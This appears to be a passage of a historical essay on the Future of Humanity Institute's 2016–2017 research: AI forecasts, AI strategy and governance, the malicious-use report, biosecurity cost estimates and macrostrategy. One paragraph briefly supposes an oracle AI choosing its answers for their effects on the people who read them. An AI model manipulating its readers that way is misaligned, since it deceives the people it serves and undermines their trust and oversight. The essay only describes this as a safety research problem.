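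The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, some of which can now be checked. One was for AI to routinely and autonomously come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by about 2059. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. So AI could prove results at that level more than 30 years before the forecast date. It is less clear whether AI meets the rest of the definition, because a person posed the problem. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a mathematician also guided the AI agents behind a recent proof in number theory.

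Respondents expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. AFP (2026), in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, reported that two Chinese companies' systems had scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is for school students, but these scores and the research results together make it very likely that AI has passed the Putnam milestone too.

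The forecast for folding laundry was too early. Respondents expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop worker by about 2022, but none could. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still presented a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts as a proof of concept. The respondents greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in at least one manual skill, so there is no simple way to correct their other dates.

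### DeepMind, AI services and oracles

FHI's links with DeepMind went back at least to January 2011, when Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference soon after founding the company. FHI reported that by early 2017 it and DeepMind were hosting monthly seminars for their AI safety researchers, but it did not list the seminars' topics or outcomes. It also mentioned that Toby Ord was collaborating with DeepMind on safety, but named no resulting publication.

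In 2017, FHI reported on AI safety work by Eric Drexler, who is best known for early work on nanotechnology. Its updates described private documents in the spring, "progress toward a publication" by July, and a larger set of documents in the autumn. Drexler was due to present his ideas at the seminars in the quarter after that, but FHI did not report whether he did. FHI published the result of this work in 2019 as a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*.

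Drexler argues that AI could become better than people at every task without anyone building a single agent with long-term goals of its own. Developers could instead build many services, each for a limited job, and use some of them to help develop others. This challenges the usual starting point of AI safety research, including the work on interruptions, which begins with an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible over time. If Drexler is right, more of the danger would come from how people combine and use the services.

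Armstrong spent much of 2017 on oracles and low-impact systems, two other ways of limiting what an AI system does. An oracle only answers questions, but it might still choose its answers for their effects on the people who read them. A low-impact system has goals that discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires, so someone has to define "impact" well enough for a machine to measure it. FHI mentioned both lines of work in each of the first three quarters of 2017 but never listed a finished paper on either, although Armstrong put papers on both online that year.

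## How did AI governance, biosecurity and macrostrategy develop?

In its summer 2016 update, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that Miles Brundage had joined as a Policy Research Fellow. He worked in the Strategic AI Research Centre, which started that year. At the time of FHI's first detailed update of 2017, only a couple of people worked on AI strategy, but within six months it was the institute's largest area.

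### Bostrom's paper on openness

The best-known early work on AI strategy in the updates is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper by the director, Bostrom. He asked whether it would be good for AI developers to release their source code promptly and publish their ideas freely. In the short term he thought it probably would be, since code costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it. He worried most about the final stages of a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities.

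If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. In a close race, a leader that needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling its system might lose its lead to someone less careful. It might also lose its lead if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait, and the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

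However, openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, which was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepted this but thought a world with many independent powers would have its own dangers. For example, if a destructive microbe were cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against, someone would probably release one eventually. He also doubted that many competing AI systems would restrain each other, because systems built from the same open code might share the same flaw. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and thought the case for other kinds depended on complex trade-offs.

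Bostrom described computing power as "fairly widely distributed". If instead only a few developers can afford enough of it, publishing the algorithms won't bring many others close to the leaders, and his main objection to openness is much weaker.

"Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", by Nick Bostrom, came out in the journal *Global Policy* in early 2017, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed it as an output of that period. Bostrom had already published a version as an FHI technical report in 2016. FHI called the paper "the first thorough investigation" of openness in AI with existential risk in mind, while Bostrom called it a preliminary analysis.

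### From a team to a programme

By September 2017, Allan Dafoe (on leave from Yale) and Carrick Flynn were organising an "AI strategy team" at FHI. Jade Leung had joined to study how to design global institutions for AI, and an intern, Tamay Besiroglu, was using game theory to model races between developers. Ben Garfinkel was researching international governance, and Baobao Zhang was surveying the public about AI regulation. Dafoe and Brundage had also written FHI's evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI.

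FHI's headings don't show how many people worked in each area, so the count below is based on what the entries describe. Each person counts once, under the subject that takes up most of their entry, or the one that comes first if there is a tie. The count includes interns, students and visitors.

| Period | AI strategy | Macrostrategy | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2017 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
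| April–June 2017 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| July–September 2017 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Bostrom is always classified under AI strategy, although he was also working on macrostrategy. Andrew Snyder-Beattie is classified under biosecurity in the first quarter, but FHI listed him under its joint heading for macrostrategy and AI strategy, which had seven people that quarter.

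The table overstates the growth in AI strategy. Flynn's entry is missing from the first quarter, and Owen Cotton-Barratt moves from macrostrategy to AI strategy because he ran a workshop and gave talks about AI. Four of the ten people in the last row were not regular FHI staff. Even so, FHI was clearly putting more of its effort into AI strategy by the end of the year.

The Future of Humanity Institute announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, in its update of 19 January 2018. Sandberg dates the launch to 2017, which fits, since FHI listed it among its highlights for October to December. The previous update mentions only a strategy team, so the programme probably got its name in the last three months of 2017. Sandberg's history doesn't give a more precise date and is slightly inconsistent about dates here. It puts the programme's first research agenda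 in 2017, but a footnote dates the agenda to 2018.

The programme was meant to follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but to concentrate on more advanced future systems. According to Sandberg, it grew into FHI's largest team and left the University in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. It outlived FHI as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg, a former colleague and so not a neutral judge, described it in 2024 as one of the leading institutions in the field.

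### From the bad-actors workshop to the malicious-use report

The updates cover one of the group's projects at almost every stage. On 19 and 20 February 2017, FHI hosted a workshop called "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence" for more than 30 experts, in partnership with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (a similar group at Cambridge) and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin from Cambridge, and the topics included automated hacking, targeted propaganda and autonomous weapons. The Cambridge group expected the workshop to lead to a research agenda, while FHI promised a report summarising the workshop.

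In July the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that an intern, Clare Lyle, was working with Brundage on the workshop report. Sebastian Farquhar was contributing to a "technical report on AI and security", presumably the same document. By autumn Brundage was finishing the report with colleagues and outside co-authors. FHI did not mention it in the January 2018 update, although it came out the following month.

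Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went well beyond a summary of the workshop. There were 26 authors, seven of them from FHI, and they had done a good deal of further research. They considered only AI that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and expected it to change the threats from attackers in three ways:

- **Existing attacks would become cheaper.** Spear phishing, for example, means sending someone a fraudulent message written specially for them. It works better than mass email but takes more labour. If AI does the labour, attackers no longer have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well.
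- **New attacks would become possible.** Attackers could imitate someone's voice, direct thousands of tiny drones at once, or exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
- **Typical attacks would change.** They would be more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

Brundage and colleagues also worried about surveillance and propaganda, especially under authoritarian governments, and thought fake videos and targeted messages could make truthful public debate harder in democracies. They did not try to settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

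Their four main recommendations are quite general. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers to consider how others might misuse their work and warn the relevant people when they foresaw harm. They also recommended borrowing methods from fields with more experience of these problems, such as computer security, and bringing a wider range of people into the discussion.

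The more specific ideas, proposed for further study, included assessing the risks of some research before publishing it and licensing access to a system from a central provider. Both would limit openness, but for a different reason from Bostrom's. He worried about developers racing each other, a danger that Brundage and colleagues considered urgent but left out of their report.

According to GovAI's web page about the report, hundreds of news organisations covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and a British justice minister and an Australian general praised it. GovAI does not mention any resulting policy changes.

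### Biosecurity

Biosecurity was a much smaller area. Piers Millett, hired in August 2016, had the only entry under that heading in the first two detailed updates of 2017. Much of his early work involved advising other organisations. For example, he briefed the World Health Organization on which pathogens to prioritise and helped with oversight of a store of samples from the Ebola epidemic.

FHI's biosecurity research became more visible that summer, with three papers in the journal *Health Security*. Kumar (2017) summarised all three in *FLI September, 2017 Newsletter*. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed that laboratories doing risky flu experiments should either buy liability insurance or have the risk added to the cost of their research proposals. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued in an essay that a global biological catastrophe was more likely to come from human technology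 than from a natural pandemic.

The third paper has the most detailed argument. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the cost of protecting people from ordinary biological attacks with the cost of protecting humanity from extinction. They used one formula for both:

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the amount spent, N is the expected number of attacks or disasters in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes.

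They used $250 billion for C, their rough estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. Following a World Bank estimate for pandemics, they assumed this spending would prevent 20% of the deaths from ordinary attacks. They assumed it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because someone who wanted to kill everyone would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. They put the loss from extinction at about 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly the total for a population of 10 billion over 1.6 million years.

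The probability of extinction was the hardest number to estimate, so they tried three methods:

- **A survey.** At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.
- **Laboratory risks.** They started from an assessment of research on dangerous flu viruses in the United States. Adjusting it for deliberate misuse and for research elsewhere gave a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
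- **Extrapolation from past attacks and wars.** In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, making an attack ten times deadlier makes it about three times rarer. They extended this pattern, and a similar one for wars, to events that kill more than five billion people, and assumed that 10% of those would end in extinction.

| Threat | Expected number in a century | Cost per life-year saved |
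|---|---|---|
| Attack killing 1–10 people | 100 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Attack killing 100–1,000 | 10 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Attack killing 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction (survey) | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction (laboratory risks) | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction (extrapolation) | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 |

With the survey's 2%, for example, the spending saves an expected 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01 life-years, or two trillion, at 12.5 cents each. Even the highest cost per life-year for reducing the risk of extinction is more than 150 times lower than the lowest for ordinary attacks. But the 1% reduction is a guess. If better health systems reduced the risk of extinction by only 0.01%, that margin would almost disappear.

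The result also depends on giving future generations the same weight as people alive now. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future costs and benefits by 5% a year, the laboratory method gave a cost of between $330,000 and $16 million per life-year. They acknowledged that on these numbers the money would do more good in ordinary healthcare, since rich countries usually consider anything below $100,000 reasonable.

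They still thought that preventing extinction was a better use of biosecurity money than preventing attacks with few casualties. That seems right for attacks that kill ten people or fewer, but it is doubtful for attacks that kill tens of thousands, where prevention costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year saved before any discounting.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their estimates rough and recommended more research before anyone spent large sums based on them. One of their cheaper suggestions was to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. Its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. In December 2017, four FHI researchers went to the convention's annual meeting in Geneva, where FHI held a side event on global catastrophic biological risks.

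Snyder-Beattie was setting up a larger biosecurity team by then. Sandberg recalls that in early 2020 the team noticed the coronavirus outbreak and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home.

### Did Finland's president follow FHI's advice?

In the first item of its autumn 2017 update, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote that Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, had spoken to the UN General Assembly about the importance of international efforts to reduce biorisks, "following FHI's advice on the subject area".

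FHI had certainly been advising Finland. The country's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report whose authors included Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie. The project was a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its policy work later moved into FHI. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped to choose three recommendations from over 100 proposals:

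- international rules for research on geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet
- international plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics
- more international attention to existential risk

The choice may reflect who took part. After one set of workshops, the Future of Humanity Institute noted that participants often gave lower ratings to direct measures, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. It said this might have reflected a bias in the group's expertise. Farquhar was still working with the Finnish government on pandemics in spring 2017, a few months before the speech.

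In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö (2017) devoted seven sentences of a long speech to health security. He called synthetic biology "an emerging threat" and asked for better prevention, national preparedness and global collaboration before the next pandemic. The official summary, *President Niinistö at the UNGA* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2017), opens with North Korea's nuclear weapons.

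Niinistö's reference to synthetic biology fits the report's concern with engineered pathogens, but he did not mention FHI, human extinction or planning exercises. He asked for national preparedness, while the report had criticised existing plans for being mostly national. He also spoke at length about climate change without mentioning geoengineering. Finland had its own reasons to talk about health security, since it was leading an international alliance on the subject with Australia.

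FHI's advice may have influenced a sentence or two, but neither the speech nor the report shows that it did. The word "following" may mean only that the speech came after the advice.

### Macrostrategy

FHI's macrostrategy projects tended to be slower. Toby Ord was preparing a book on existential risk in early 2017, and by autumn it was taking up most of his time. It was published in 2020 as *The Precipice*. Sandberg calls it the first book on the subject for a wide audience and says that a British prime minister quoted it at the UN General Assembly. A direct quotation is much better evidence of influence than anything in Niinistö's speech. Sandberg was starting to prepare his own book, *Grand Futures*, in mid-2017, and it was still unpublished in 2024.

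A quicker project was Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's (2017) *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, on why advanced civilisations might wait for a colder universe. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot weather. Erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a physical constant, so the same energy allows more erasures when it is colder. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will level off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years, so waiting could allow about 10³⁰ times as much computation. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected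 that this assumes the entropy (disorder) from erasing bits has to go into that radiation. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and could absorb the entropy instead, one bit for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of space. Until a civilisation had used up all the matter it could reach, it would therefore gain nothing by waiting. Sandberg agreed that his critics had summarised the argument fairly, and their objection seems to defeat the original version.
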